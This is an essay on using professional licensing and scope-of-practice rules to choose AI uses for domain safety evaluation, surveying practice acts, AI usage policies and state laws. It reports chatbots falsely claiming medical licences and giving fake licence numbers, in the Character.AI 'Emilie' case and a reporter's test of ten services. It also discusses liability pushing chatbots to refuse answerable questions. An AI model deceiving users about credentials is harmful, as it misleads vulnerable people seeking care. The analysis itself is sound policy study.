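# Using professional scope-of-practice rules to decide which AI uses need domain safety evaluation

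## What are scope-of-practice rules, and how could they sort AI uses?

Scope-of-practice rules are the part of professional law that sets which acts a licence holder may perform for other people, and under what supervision. In a typical system, a doctor may diagnose and prescribe, a pharmacist may dispense what the doctor prescribed, and someone without a licence may do neither for a stranger, however much they know. Licensing laws reserve certain work for people whom a public authority has approved. They extend well beyond medicine and law. Roughly a quarter of US workers held an occupational licence when the White House (2016) published its figures. Licensed workers who moved house were also 24 percent less likely than comparable unlicensed workers to move to a different state, which suggests that the rules are often local.

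General-purpose AI models answer questions in all of these fields. Testing a model properly in any one of them requires experts in that field, and no developer or government can recruit experts for every subject a user might raise, so someone has to choose which fields to test. One proposal, the licence map, would treat the work that societies already reserve for licence holders as the list of high-stakes AI uses.

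Such a list could inform two decisions. The first is where to run a domain safety evaluation, in which experts in a field help test an AI system for errors that could cause serious harm in that field. The second is which uses to restrict, either by forbidding them or by allowing them only under conditions such as review by a qualified person. A needless evaluation wastes some experts' time, while a needless restriction takes a useful answer away from everyone who would have asked for it. A list could therefore easily be good enough for deciding what to evaluate but far too crude for deciding what to restrict.

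### From no rules to a licence

Licensing is the strictest of four levels of occupational regulation, and makes it an offence to do the work without a licence. At the lowest level, a trade has no rules of its own. Anyone may set up as a life coach, for example, and an unhappy client has only general consumer law and the courts. The next level is certification, in which a public or private body vouches for someone's competence but customers may still hire a person without the certificate. Above that is the protected title, where the law restricts who may use the name but lets anyone do the work. Real schemes mix these levels. Under Pennsylvania's *PA Athletic Training Code (Certification)*, which the state added to its medical law in 2001, a state board certifies athletic trainers and only certified people may use the title, but the section doesn't ban others from doing the work.

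The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2018/958* (2018) requires member states to check that a new restriction on a profession is proportionate before they adopt it, and its preamble explains which kinds of restriction suit which risks. A protected title or a public register should be enough where the risk falls only on the customer and the customer can reasonably choose whether to use a qualified person. Reserved activities are for preventing serious harm to public interests such as health. Even then, qualification rules count as necessary only where product safety law or consumer law cannot prevent the harm.

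Legislatures have not always followed that theory. If they had, the licence map would be close to right, because reserved acts would be those where mistakes do serious harm and customers cannot protect themselves. The directive grew out of a review in which member states screened all their professional regulations. The review found unclear criteria and uneven scrutiny. In the United States, the White House concluded that licensing policies do not always reflect a careful weighing of costs and benefits.

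Under the preamble, European Union member states should also consider that technology can shrink or widen the knowledge gap between professionals and customers. For example, a patient with a good chatbot may know more than the legislature assumed, but a chatbot that gives bad answers in a confident tone may leave a patient worse off than having no chatbot.

### How a practice act works

A practice act is the statute that defines a licensed profession, its scope and the penalties for practising without a licence. Ontario's *Regulated Health Professions Act, 1991* is a clear example. It covers 26 health professions, from medicine to homeopathy, and lists 14 "controlled acts" that only holders of specified licences may perform. Lawyers elsewhere call these reserved acts. A separate statute for each profession authorises its members to perform particular controlled acts.

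The 14 controlled acts include cutting below the skin, setting a fracture, giving an injection, delivering a baby, and prescribing or dispensing a drug. Telling someone which disease is causing their symptoms is also one, but only where it is reasonably foreseeable that the person will rely on the diagnosis. Most of the acts must be done physically, but by a rough count, six include something a text-only system could attempt: diagnosis, prescribing drugs, prescribing glasses, prescribing hearing aids, ordering treatment with certain forms of energy, and psychotherapy for serious disorders.

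Ontario loosens the rule by letting a licence holder delegate a controlled act to someone else, subject to the profession's regulations. How closely the licence holder must then supervise is a hard question, and English courts have disagreed about delegation in litigation. Solicitors Journal's *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* describes how a law firm's head of commercial litigation issued court proceedings without a practising certificate. The first judge held that unauthorised staff who conduct litigation break the law even under a solicitor's supervision. In 2026 the Court of Appeal disagreed. It held that the person who "carries on" litigation is whoever directs, controls and takes responsibility for it. Staff may therefore do the tasks if the authorised individual "retains responsibility for the tasks delegated", a phrase from the ruling quoted in *Mazur decision* (Crowther, Williams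 and Brain, 2026).

The court also did not require licence holders to approve every step. Solicitors Journal reports that complex or risky matters may need such approval, but that general instructions and periodic sampling may be enough for routine debt claims. The case was about human staff, and a court might not treat software the same way. But it shows that supervision by a licence holder can mean anything from approving every step to checking a sample of files.

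Exemptions loosen the rule further. Ontario lets anyone perform controlled acts as first aid in an emergency, lets students perform them under supervision, and lets people diagnose or inject members of their own household, though not prescribe for them. Self-care needs no exemption, because the ban covers only acts done in the course of providing health care to an individual. The Legal Services Board's *Reserved legal activities* explains that English law similarly lets people conduct their own litigation and lets a court allow a lay helper to speak for them. General information, such as a book on fractures, is usually exempt for the same reason as self-care, because it doesn't provide care to a particular person.

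Tasks covered by these exemptions can still be unsafe. An injection from a parent can go wrong in the same ways as one from a neighbour, but the parent is exempt because of the relationship and practical need. Anyone using a practice act to choose evaluations should therefore include the exempt tasks, especially since many people will consult chatbots at home.

Scope-of-practice rules are enforced through penalties for unlicensed practice, which means performing reserved acts, or claiming to be a licence holder, without the licence. In Ontario, someone who unlawfully performs a controlled act faces a fine of up to $25,000, up to a year in prison, or both, and the maximum fine doubles for a repeat offence. Employers can also be fined, as can directors of an employing company who went along with the offence.

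### Broad definitions and short lists

Practice acts differ most in how they draw the boundary. Pennsylvania defines a whole profession. The law firm Cooley quotes the state's definition of medicine as the art and science whose objectives are "the cure of diseases and the preservation of the health of man". The statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *Pennsylvania Statutes Title 63 P.S. Professions and Occupations*, also prohibits anyone who is not a medical doctor from practising medicine, purporting to practise it, using a title that implies authority to practise it, or otherwise claiming that authority. Cooley infers that the bar for proving a violation looks low, since claiming to hold a licence may be enough, even without treating anyone. Read literally, the definition is wide enough to cover gym instructors. It identifies a domain for test designers but doesn't help them choose tasks within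 it.

England and Wales went to the other extreme. *Legal Services Act 2007, Section 12* (2007) reserves six activities: appearing in court, conducting litigation, preparing certain legal instruments (chiefly for transferring land), preparing probate papers, notarial work and administering oaths. Anyone may do other legal work. The Legal Services Board confirms that giving legal advice is unreserved, and the definition of instruments leaves out wills. An untrained person may therefore write a stranger's will for money, although preparing the papers to prove that will after the death is a reserved activity.

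The official commentary on the *Legal Services Act 2007* notes that earlier law already regulated all six activities, so this odd boundary was inherited rather than drawn from a new ranking of legal work by danger. The commentary also notes that the Lord Chancellor may add activities to the list by order.

Ontario's list has a better claim to track harm. According to CRTO's *Controlled Acts, Public Domain & Authorized Acts*, a guide from the province's regulator of respiratory therapists, the 14 acts pose a significant risk of harm to the public. Because this is a regulator describing its own statute, it is evidence of what the list is meant to do but weak evidence that the list does it. Separately from the list, the statute forbids anyone but a licence holder acting within their scope of practice to treat or advise a person about their health where serious bodily harm could foreseeably result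 from the advice or an omission from it. Emergencies, household members and some kinds of counselling are again exempt. Of all the provisions here, this restriction on treatment and advice comes closest to what an AI evaluator wants to know, and it uses foreseeable harm directly as its test.

The same model would therefore have different high-stakes uses in different places. Under Pennsylvania's definition of medicine, nearly every conversation about health would count as high-stakes. Under the English list, drafting a court claim would count, but advising someone on whether to bring it would not.

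### Three claims in one proposal

People who find the licence map attractive may have any of three claims in mind:

1. Licensed work shows which domains to evaluate.
2. Reserved acts show which tasks within those domains to test.
3. Licence holders should stand between the model and the public.

Each can be true without the others. Medicine may well deserve evaluation even if the controlled acts are a poor list of test tasks, since most of them are physical and much dangerous advice never becomes a prescription. Conversely, reserved acts might pick out the right tasks in medicine and pharmacy even if the full list of licensed occupations produces so many false alarms (uses marked as high-stakes although little can go wrong) that it is useless for choosing domains.

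The claim that licence holders should review AI output is less closely tied to the other claims. If testing shows that a model makes fewer mistakes on a reserved act than professionals do, the act was worth testing, but the case for requiring a professional's review is weaker. If the reserved acts turn out to have little to do with danger, someone might still want a licence holder involved, because a licence holder can lose a livelihood over a bad decision. Evidence about where errors do damage would support the choice of domains and tasks, but requiring a licence holder's review needs evidence that the review improves results enough to justify the cost and delay.

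### Two drugs, three questions

Practice acts mostly leave general information alone and regulate tailored advice, which is a recommendation applied to one person's circumstances. One example of general information is that taking warfarin with ibuprofen raises the risk of a serious bleed. Warfarin, which people take to prevent strokes and other dangerous clots, slows blood clotting, and ibuprofen, an ordinary painkiller, can make the stomach bleed.

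A user might ask why pharmacists warn against combining certain drugs. The correct answer is the same for a nursing student, a novelist and a patient. It isn't about a particular person, and it doesn't explain anyone's symptoms or prescribe anything, so giving it involves none of Ontario's controlled acts.

Or the user might write, "I'm on warfarin and my back hurts. Can I take ibuprofen?" Now a particular person has a decision to make, and the model's answer determines whether it has given general information or a recommendation. If it repeats the standard warning and suggests asking a pharmacist about other painkillers, it has given general information that happens to fit this user. If it replies "two tablets will be fine for you", it has made a recommendation. The Ontario backstop probably also applies, since a serious bleed is a foreseeable result.

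In the last version, the person asks, "I've taken ibuprofen with my warfarin for three days and my gums are bleeding. Should I stop my dose tonight?" The answer depends on why they take warfarin, what their last clotting test showed and whether they are bleeding anywhere else, so a textbook alone can't settle it. Skipping the dose could contribute to a clot, and taking it could make a bleed worse. Any yes or no is therefore tailored advice. Attributing the bleeding to the drugs comes close to a diagnosis that the person will rely on, and changing the dose comes close to prescribing. An answer could be dangerous simply because it left out the need for prompt medical help.

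Cooley draws a similar line for chatbots, between giving generic stress-management tips and asking about symptoms, offering a diagnosis or recommending treatment. If a model responds to the back-pain question by asking for the user's age, dose and latest test result, it is collecting the facts that turn information into advice, and the user may not notice the change.

This line matters a great deal for restriction but much less for evaluation. The question about tonight's dose is the obvious candidate for a rule requiring a pharmacist or doctor. But a model that wrongly described the combination as harmless could injure people even if they never mentioned their gums, so a sensible test would include all three versions.

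### Licensing the builders, licensing the models

Two other proposals sound like the licence map and concern different things. (Licensing an AI system itself as a practitioner is another idea again.)

One proposal would license the people who build AI. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, calls it "a regulatory oddity" that societies license professions but not the developers of systems meant to augment or replace professional expertise. He suggests starting with developers of high-risk or public-sector systems, such as facial recognition for policing. Licensing would be difficult, as his paper shows, because AI development lacks medicine's common aim, long-established norms, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and power to end a career.

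Sharma, in a 2025 article for the *Washington University Law Review*, goes further and would require every engineer who builds commercial AI products to hold a licence, with standardised training, binding technical and ethical guidelines, and tribunals to discipline malpractice. Part of the appeal is that an engineer whose licence is at stake has a reason to refuse an order to ship something unsafe. Her main example is the COVID-19 tools rushed out in 2020, which reviewers found full of basic errors. Developers had built, tested and deployed some of them within four weeks. A licensed engineer might well have prevented some of those errors, but the licence would not have shown which medical tasks needed a doctor's review.

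The other proposal would license the model, or the company releasing it. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, discuss requiring a government permit to deploy the most capable general-purpose models widely, and perhaps to develop them too, since thieves can steal a model before its release. They compare this to air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, where a firm needs permission before it starts a dangerous activity. Their concerns include models that could help a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon or evade human control. They reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where large-scale harm is possible and other regulation looks inadequate, and they thought it could be excessive for the systems of 2023. Such a permit depends on the worst a model could do, whoever is using it, so a model could easily qualify and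 still give bad advice about warfarin.

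## Where does licensing already decide what AI may do?

AI companies and several US states already use three kinds of rules based on professional licensing to decide what AI systems may do. False-claim rules forbid passing an AI system off as a licence holder. Reserved-act rules forbid using the system for work that only licence holders may do, even if everyone knows it is software. Reviewer rules allow that work provided a licensed or otherwise qualified person checks it. Some of these rules restrict far more use than others. A chatbot could comply with a false-claim rule and still answer every question about warfarin and ibuprofen, while a strict reserved-act rule might stop it from telling anyone whether to take tonight's dose.

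### OpenAI's licence clause

AI companies set these rules mainly through usage policies, the terms that customers accept to use a model. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), in force from 29 October 2025, prohibited using its services to provide "tailored advice that requires a license" without "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", and gave legal and medical advice as examples.

The clause did not list which advice requires a licence, so customers had to check local law. Under this clause, a firm selling an app that advises tenants on their disputes would not have needed a lawyer in England, where giving legal advice does not require a licence, but would probably have needed one in most US states. The policy also did not define "appropriate involvement". The English ruling on delegated litigation suggests it could mean anything from approving every answer to checking a few.

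Soon after the update, posts on LinkedIn claimed that ChatGPT could no longer give medical or legal advice. OpenAI denied it. Karan Singhal, who leads its health AI work, wrote that "Model behaviour remains unchanged" (quoted in Kanchwala, 2025, *'No Change In Our Terms', ChatGPT Exec Denies Reports Of Restrictions*). The technology news site The Decoder pointed out that earlier versions of the policy already had a line about advice that requires a licence. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reported that ChatGPT would still draft a contract for anyone who asked.

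So the clause bound OpenAI's customers but didn't change the model. Lawyers who spoke to Bloomberg Government thought its purpose was to limit OpenAI's liability. Brenda Leong, who directs the AI division of the law firm ZwillGen, believed the company wanted to shift as much responsibility as possible to the user. OpenAI didn't comment on its intent, so this is an inference, though a reasonable one. Oliver Roberts, of the firm Holtzman Vogel, wasn't sure the shift would hold up in court, but he thought the clause would let OpenAI countersue a user who accused it of malpractice, for breaking the terms. He expected the clause to have the biggest effect on people who represent themselves in court, because they would keep using ChatGPT for legal advice anyway. Licensing law generally doesn't restrict those people, so if Roberts is right, the 2025 clause was stricter than the law it relied on.

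The current version, effective 20 November 2026, mostly fixes this. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) applies the licence clause to "building or offering AI tools that provide others with tailored advice" when that advice requires a licence. The clause now clearly excludes someone who asks ChatGPT about their own back pain and warfarin, but it covers a pharmacy chain that builds its own chatbot on the same model. Ontario treats self-care similarly.

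The changed policy binds OpenAI's customers but not OpenAI itself. The pharmacy chain must involve a licensed professional before its chatbot gives tailored advice about ibuprofen, but ChatGPT can give the same answer without one. There may be a good reason for this, since users of a pharmacy's chatbot could easily assume that a pharmacist oversees it, but a wrong answer would do the same harm in either case.

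Under the 2026 version, customers also may not "state or imply that the AI itself holds professional credentials or ...". A separate rule forbids automating high-stakes actions without human review in 12 areas, including medicine, law, housing, employment and migration. The 2025 version of that rule covered only "decisions". The new wording also covers transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect someone, which matters now that AI agents can file a form or move money by themselves.

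The high-stakes rule requires only that the reviewer be human. A company whose medical tool both advises patients and books their treatment therefore faces two standards. A licensed professional must review the advice. If the booking counts as high-stakes, someone must review that too, but apparently any person can do it. Local law may require more.

### Anthropic's "qualified person"

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began with a rule about professionals and has moved towards one about competence. Its *Usage Policy* (2024), effective that June, required review by "a qualified professional in that field" when a business used Claude in listed high-risk areas to advise consumers or make decisions about individuals. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) clarified that these requirements applied to consumer-facing outputs, not dealings between businesses.

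The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms. The policy requires a "qualified person" to review a high-risk recommendation before it reaches an individual who might rely on it, or before anyone uses it to carry out a decision. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation and remains responsible for its accuracy. To qualify, a person needs "the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field", and a licence only "where applicable law requires one for the underlying activity".

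OpenAI's licence clause uses licensing law to decide both which advice needs a professional and who counts as one. Anthropic itself lists the kinds of advice that need a reviewer, and uses licensing law only to decide who qualifies as one. Legal advice is on Anthropic's list regardless of location, so the tenants' app needs a reviewer in England too, but an experienced housing adviser without a practising certificate could review its advice there.

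The list has 11 areas. The medical entry covers diagnosing a condition, interpreting someone's symptoms or test results to advise on treatment, and starting, stopping or adjusting a medication. This is close to what a practice act reserves, and it includes the question about tonight's warfarin from the person with bleeding gums. The legal entry covers advice on a specific matter and preparing documents for someone to sign or file, so it would include writing a will for a stranger, which an untrained person may lawfully do in England. Several other entries, such as choosing tenants or screening job applicants, concern work that rarely needs a licence.

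The exclusions also roughly follow the line that practice acts draw around tailored advice. General information needs no reviewer if it isn't applied to an individual's circumstances, and neither does wellness content or an explanation of a diagnosis that a qualified person has already given. The exclusions share the practice acts' weakness as a guide to which uses need testing.

One of Anthropic's exemptions has no obvious precedent in licensing law. Where the law permits, a business may act without human review on a recommendation that is wholly favourable to the individual, such as paying an insurance claim or approving care that a clinician has ordered. This exemption depends on who would be hurt by a mistake, which is much closer to what a safety evaluator cares about. Practice acts don't usually work this way. In Ontario, an unlicensed person who gives a correct and welcome diagnosis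 has still performed a controlled act.

The current policy also covers physical actions, which the 2024 list of high-risk uses did not. If hardware acts on Claude's outputs without human approval and could injure someone, a qualified individual must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment, or a controller independent of the model, must enforce any limits on speed, force, temperature or dose. These engineering controls apply whether or not the work normally needs a licence. Unlike a reviewer's signature, they still protect people when the model makes a mistake that nobody notices.

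### Google and Meta

Google's general policy, the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), hardly uses licensing. It forbids automated decisions that materially harm individual rights "without human supervision in high-risk domains", with healthcare, law, employment and insurance among its examples, but it doesn't require the supervisor to have any particular qualification. It also forbids misleading claims of expertise in sensitive areas such as health, but only where the purpose is to deceive, so a hobbyist who creates a fictional doctor for entertainment might well comply. OpenAI's ban on implying credentials does not depend on an intent to deceive.

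Google's terms for software developers have been much stricter about medicine. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) barred developers from using its Gemini models "in clinical practice, to provide medical advice", or in any way that needs a medical device regulator's approval. That is a reserved-act rule with no exception for licence holders. Even a hospital whose doctors carefully reviewed the output could not have built a clinical tool under those terms. ConductAtlas reports that in 2026 the terms still prohibited clinical uses and uses regulated by medical device law. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, which covers a separate collection of models for health developers, is less strict and bars only the "illegal or unlicensed practice of any vocation or profession".

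Meta uses nearly the same words for its Llama models, which anyone can download and run. The *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* and the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* both prohibit the "unauthorized or unlicensed practice of any profession", including financial, legal and health practice. This clause relies almost entirely on licensing. It covers every profession that any jurisdiction licenses, whether or not mistakes there are dangerous, and leaves out every dangerous activity that nobody licenses, though other clauses cover some of those, such as operating heavy machinery. It is also hard to enforce, because Meta can't see what people do with a model on their own computers. ConductAtlas's record of the August 2026 terms shows that developers who use Meta's models through its online service accept a separate acceptable use policy, so the Llama wording doesn't settle what they may build.

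Somantix Ledger's *Meta Adjusts Global AI Terms*, an item in a newsletter about platform terms, reports that Meta's 2026 terms prohibit ordinary users of its own assistant from soliciting medical, financial or legal advice. These terms restrict the person asking, whereas practice acts usually penalise the unlicensed practitioner and not the patient. The same update removed "psychological" from the list of forbidden advice, even though states had by then begun to restrict AI therapy.

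A company can also train a restriction into the model, which affects users who never read the terms. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) quotes Meta's technical report on Llama 2, an earlier model. The report listed "unqualified advice", such as medical, financial and legal advice, among the risks Meta wanted to reduce by training the model on human feedback. The term is a slightly odd fit for a language model, which has no qualifications. Such training could make a model withhold good answers along with bad ones.

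Meta's internal chatbot rules show that a company can restrict professional advice and still permit unsafe answers. In August 2025, Dawn's *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* carried a Reuters review of the rules. They barred chatbots from giving definitive legal, healthcare or financial advice but allowed them to generate false medical information. A chatbot could presumably have complied while making a false claim about a drug, provided it declined to recommend the drug.

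### Pennsylvania and the psychiatrist called Emilie

Pennsylvania has tried to apply an ordinary practice act, its Medical Practice Act, to a chatbot. On 1 May 2026, the state sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets people talk to customisable characters, many created by other users. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) asks the Commonwealth Court to stop the company from practising medicine unlawfully under the act.

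The case centres on a character called Emilie. Insurance Journal's *Pennsylvania Sues Character AI, Says Chatbot Poses as Doctors* (2026) reports that an investigator from the state's licensing agency opened an account and posed as a patient with depression. Emilie allegedly claimed to be licensed to practise psychiatry in Pennsylvania and the United Kingdom. According to the law firm Dechert, the other allegations are that a user had created Emilie and that the character offered psychiatric assessments and claimed to have attended medical school and practised for seven years. When asked directly about a Pennsylvania licence, it said it had one and gave a false number. By mid-April, users had interacted with it more than 45,000 times.

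Pennsylvania is seeking a preliminary injunction and an order to stop companion chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and from providing medical advice, according to the governor's announcement, *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*. The part about posing, which would cover false licence numbers, is a false-claim rule. Because Pennsylvania defines medicine very broadly, the part about advice, a reserved-act rule, could apply widely, perhaps even to chatbots that have never pretended to be anything but software.

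The state does not need to show that Emilie's advice was bad. Under the section of the Medical Practice Act it relies on, "it shall not be necessary to show that any person is individually injured". The alleged violation would be the same even if a panel of psychiatrists read the conversations and found the assessments excellent. This makes sense for human impostors, because a state shouldn't have to wait for a fake surgeon to hurt somebody. It also means that a win for the state would be poor evidence that the chatbot's advice was dangerous.

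Character.AI has for years shown users a notice that characters are not real people and that what they say should be treated as fiction. The company would naturally base a defence on that notice and on the fact that a user created Emilie. It could also compare Emilie to an actor who plays a doctor on television, who isn't practising medicine, but the actor doesn't ask viewers about their symptoms. A general notice about fiction is also hard to reconcile with giving a specific licence number to someone who asked whether the licence was real. It is also unclear who, if anyone, practised medicine. The statute applies to a "person", so a court would have to find either that the company practised through its software or that hosting the character was enough.

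Chatbots on other services have behaved as Emilie did. In June 2026 a reporter for the news site Spotlight PA repeated the state's exercise on ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots, presenting invented symptoms and asking for a diagnosis (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*). Chatbots on five sites, Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI, gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when prompted. In some cases the reporter had written the description that made the chatbot play a doctor, so the exercise doesn't measure how often ordinary users meet one. It does show that anyone can easily check compliance with a false-claim rule. Checking whether the diagnoses were any good would have required doctors and much more time.

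### New York's bill and the therapy laws

New York's Senate Bill 7263, as introduced in 2025, would apply the boundaries of licensed professions directly to chatbots. It would bar companies from letting their chatbots give any substantive response or advice, or take any action, that would be a crime of unauthorised practice or unauthorised use of a professional title if a human did the same. The bill covers medicine, dentistry, pharmacy, nursing, psychology, social work, engineering, architecture and several other licensed professions, but not diving instruction. It treats the unauthorised practice of law similarly.

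Under this bill, users could sue for their actual losses, and for legal costs if the violation was wilful. Telling users they were talking to a machine would not by itself protect the company, so a defence like Character.AI's notice would be much weaker. A user who sued would have to show a loss, whereas Pennsylvania's medical board does not have to. Harm would therefore affect the payout but not which conversations the bill forbids.

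A law that judges AI output as if a human had said it needs no new definitions for AI, but the old definitions can be very poor. The legal ethics lawyer Anthony Davis told Bloomberg Government that states often define the practice of law simply as what lawyers do, which doesn't help in deciding whether software is practising it. Courts have had to decide case by case. In 2014 the South Carolina Supreme Court held that LegalZoom, a website that prepares documents for a fee, was not practising law when it filled in forms with information that customers had supplied. A chatbot that chooses which clauses a customer needs is doing something different, and one conversation can easily move from filling in the form to choosing the clauses. Free-speech law may also limit such rules, and a 1967 conviction over a best-selling book on estate planning has already been overturned on those grounds.

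A company that might have to pay damages would probably refuse some questions it could legally answer. If it can't tell whether an answer about a load-bearing wall counts as engineering, refusing is less risky than answering. The bill could therefore restrict more than the practice acts do, even though it copies their test.

Other states have concentrated on therapy. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, November 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. "Ban" describes these laws only roughly, as the two from 2025 show.

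Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act allows only licensed professionals to offer or provide therapy, including therapy through AI. A therapist may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and notes, but may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations with clients or make therapeutic decisions independently. The therapist must also review and approve any treatment plan that AI generates. The Act therefore applies a reserved-act rule to therapeutic conversations and a reviewer rule to treatment plans. A therapist can't delegate the conversation to AI even while monitoring every message, so the Act is stricter about AI than many practice acts are about human assistants. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

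The Illinois law doesn't apply to religious counselling, peer support, or self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. Much therefore depends on how a company describes its product. A chatbot sold as an AI therapist is illegal, but people may also describe their panic attacks to a general-purpose assistant, which is no safer for them just because the company doesn't call it therapy.

Nevada's Assembly Bill 406 combines a false-claim rule with a reserved-act rule. An AI provider may not claim that its system can provide professional mental or behavioural health care, and may not program it to provide a service that would count as such care if a person provided it. The maximum civil penalty is $15,000. California, which isn't on Ruder's list, passed a narrower law in 2025, Assembly Bill 489, which extends existing bans on falsely implying a health care licence to companies that develop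 or deploy AI and lets the professional boards enforce them. A company can comply by removing the title from its chatbot, without changing what the chatbot discusses with users.

### Plenty of reviewers, hardly any tests

Sorted by kind, the main rules look like this:

| Rule | False claims to a licence | Reserved acts | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Forbidden | Tailored licensed advice to others forbidden without a professional | Licensed professional for that advice; any human for high-stakes actions |
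| Anthropic, November 2026 | Misrepresenting credentials forbidden | No separate ban | Qualified person, licensed where the law requires it |
| Google, general policy | Forbidden if meant to deceive | No separate ban | Any human, for decisions that harm rights |
| Google, Gemini developer terms of 2024 | Not specifically covered | Medical advice and clinical practice forbidden | No exception |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Not specifically covered | Unlicensed practice of any profession forbidden | None required |
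| Pennsylvania's medical law | Forbidden | Unlicensed medicine forbidden | No special rule for AI |
| New York's bill, as introduced | Forbidden | Conduct that would be unlicensed practice by a human forbidden | No special rule |
| Illinois's therapy law | Advertising unlicensed therapy forbidden | AI therapy conversations forbidden | Licensed professional for treatment plans |
| Nevada's therapy law | Forbidden | AI mental health care forbidden | Mainly administrative use by professionals |

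None of these rules requires a company to run a domain safety evaluation before release. The closest company policy is Anthropic's advice on hardware, which is that users "should assess and understand" what could go wrong, how badly it could affect people, and how much control they keep over the model. The customer does this risk assessment, and the advice doesn't specify any experts or a pass mark. OpenAI's policy permits evaluation and benchmarking of its models but prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", so outsiders who want to test medical answers for dangerous errors might want to check with the company first.

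Google's 2024 developer terms excluded any use that needed approval from medical device regulators, which are among the few public bodies that can demand evidence about a health product before it goes on sale. The terms therefore kept Google's models out of the products most likely to be tested in this way. This was a cautious choice for the company, but it did not test how well the models handled the medical questions that people would ask them anyway.

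Under a reviewer rule, a pharmacist who checks every answer about warfarin will presumably catch many of the bad ones. But the pharmacist sees one answer at a time, so this review doesn't replace an evaluation of the model. Somebody has to record and count the corrections to learn, for example, that the model goes wrong mostly with older patients, or mostly when the user forgets to mention a second drug. None of the policies or laws in the table requires that. It would take little extra work, and the reviews would then provide evidence about the model as well as protect individual customers.

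Utah comes closer to requiring a test. Its 2025 law on mental health chatbots, House Bill 452, gives a supplier a legal defence if, among other conditions, it has filed and followed a written policy for the product. The policy must describe how licensed therapists take part in development and how the supplier tests the chatbot before release and regularly afterwards. The tests are supposed to ensure that the chatbot's output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. Suppliers can forgo the defence, so the law encourages this testing without requiring it. The licensed therapist serves as the standard for comparison and need not review what the chatbot tells users. However, the risk of ordinary therapy is hard to measure well enough to make that comparison. Separately, the state's pilot of AI prescription renewals ties permission to checks on performance.

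## Are licensed occupations the dangerous ones?

Licensed occupations tend to be more dangerous to the public than unlicensed ones, but there are many exceptions. Every US state licenses barbers, while fewer than half license perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine during open-heart surgery. How useful licensing rules are for deciding which AI uses need domain safety evaluation depends on how common such exceptions are and whether a simple rule can correct for them.

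### Why occupations become licensed

Economists have two main explanations for licensing. The first is that it protects buyers who can't judge what they are buying. Kenneth Arrow made this case for medicine in 1963. Patients can't try out a treatment in advance, and often can't tell afterwards whether the doctor helped, so society limits who may offer it. George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars explained what can happen without such protection. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then stop selling, average quality falls, and buyers offer even less. Akerlof named licensing as one remedy, giving doctors, lawyers and barbers as examples. In 1979 Hayne Leland showed that a minimum standard can make buyers in such a market better off, but that a profession allowed to choose its own standard will tend to set it too high.

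The second explanation is that licensing protects people already in the trade from competition. Milton Friedman observed in 1962 that the pressure for a licence comes from the occupation and hardly ever from its customers. He thought certification would inform customers just as well without barring anyone from practising, even in medicine. George Stigler argued more generally in 1971 that any occupation with "enough political power to utilize the state will seek to control entry". The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, gives an example in its review of licensing in Michigan. The state repealed its licence for dietitians and nutritionists in 2014, after a state committee found no clear benefit to public health and safety. In 2021 practitioners backed a bill to bring it back, and many of them would have received the new licence automatically.

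If only the first explanation were true, a licence would be strong evidence that an occupation is dangerous, but if only the second were true, it would mostly be evidence that the occupation had lobbied effectively.

### What predicted American licensing laws

Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025) tested both explanations in *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*. They recorded when each of 48 states regulated each of more than 250 occupations between 1870 and 2020, mostly by reading the statutes. Those occupations cover over 90 percent of regulated jobs in the country.

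In their model, a politician chooses how much training each occupation must have. The politician tries to maximise political contributions plus public welfare weighted by ψ (psi). Professional associations offer contributions in return for the rules they want. The result is the same as if the politician gave everyone in an association a weight of 1 + ψ and everyone else a weight of ψ. If ψ is 0.5, an association member counts three times as much as a customer.

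Required training then ends up too long whenever it costs association members less than it costs the average worker. It usually does, because new licensing laws tend to exempt people who already do the job. But members also gain when customers value the training, since demand for their services rises. The model therefore predicts more licensing of risky work even if the politician cares only about contributions (ψ = 0), so a link between danger and licensing wouldn't refute Friedman and Stigler. This hardly matters for the licence map, because a list drawn up for selfish reasons could still be accurate.

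Carollo and colleagues measured danger by scoring occupations on "criticality", which combines how serious a mistake would be with how freely and how often the worker makes decisions. They also scored how complex the work is and how much direct contact with other people it involves. They predicted all the scores from written descriptions of the tasks, partly because workers in a licensed job might overstate its risk. The scores describe what could plausibly go wrong, and nobody checked them against injuries.

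Danger does predict regulation. In 2020 an occupation one standard deviation above average in criticality was about seven percentage points more likely to be regulated in a given state. That is a substantial increase, since only about 17 percent of state-occupation combinations were regulated. Still, such an occupation had about a one in four chance of being regulated if it was otherwise average. Complexity had a similar effect.

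Direct contact with people had the largest effect, at about nine points, which helps explain why barbers are licensed. On the 2017 task descriptions, barbers were 1.27 standard deviations below average in criticality but 1.07 above average in contact. Contact with the public is a sensible reason to license a person, because there may be nobody else to check the work. But it doesn't help rank the uses of a chatbot, because a chatbot deals directly with the public whatever the subject.

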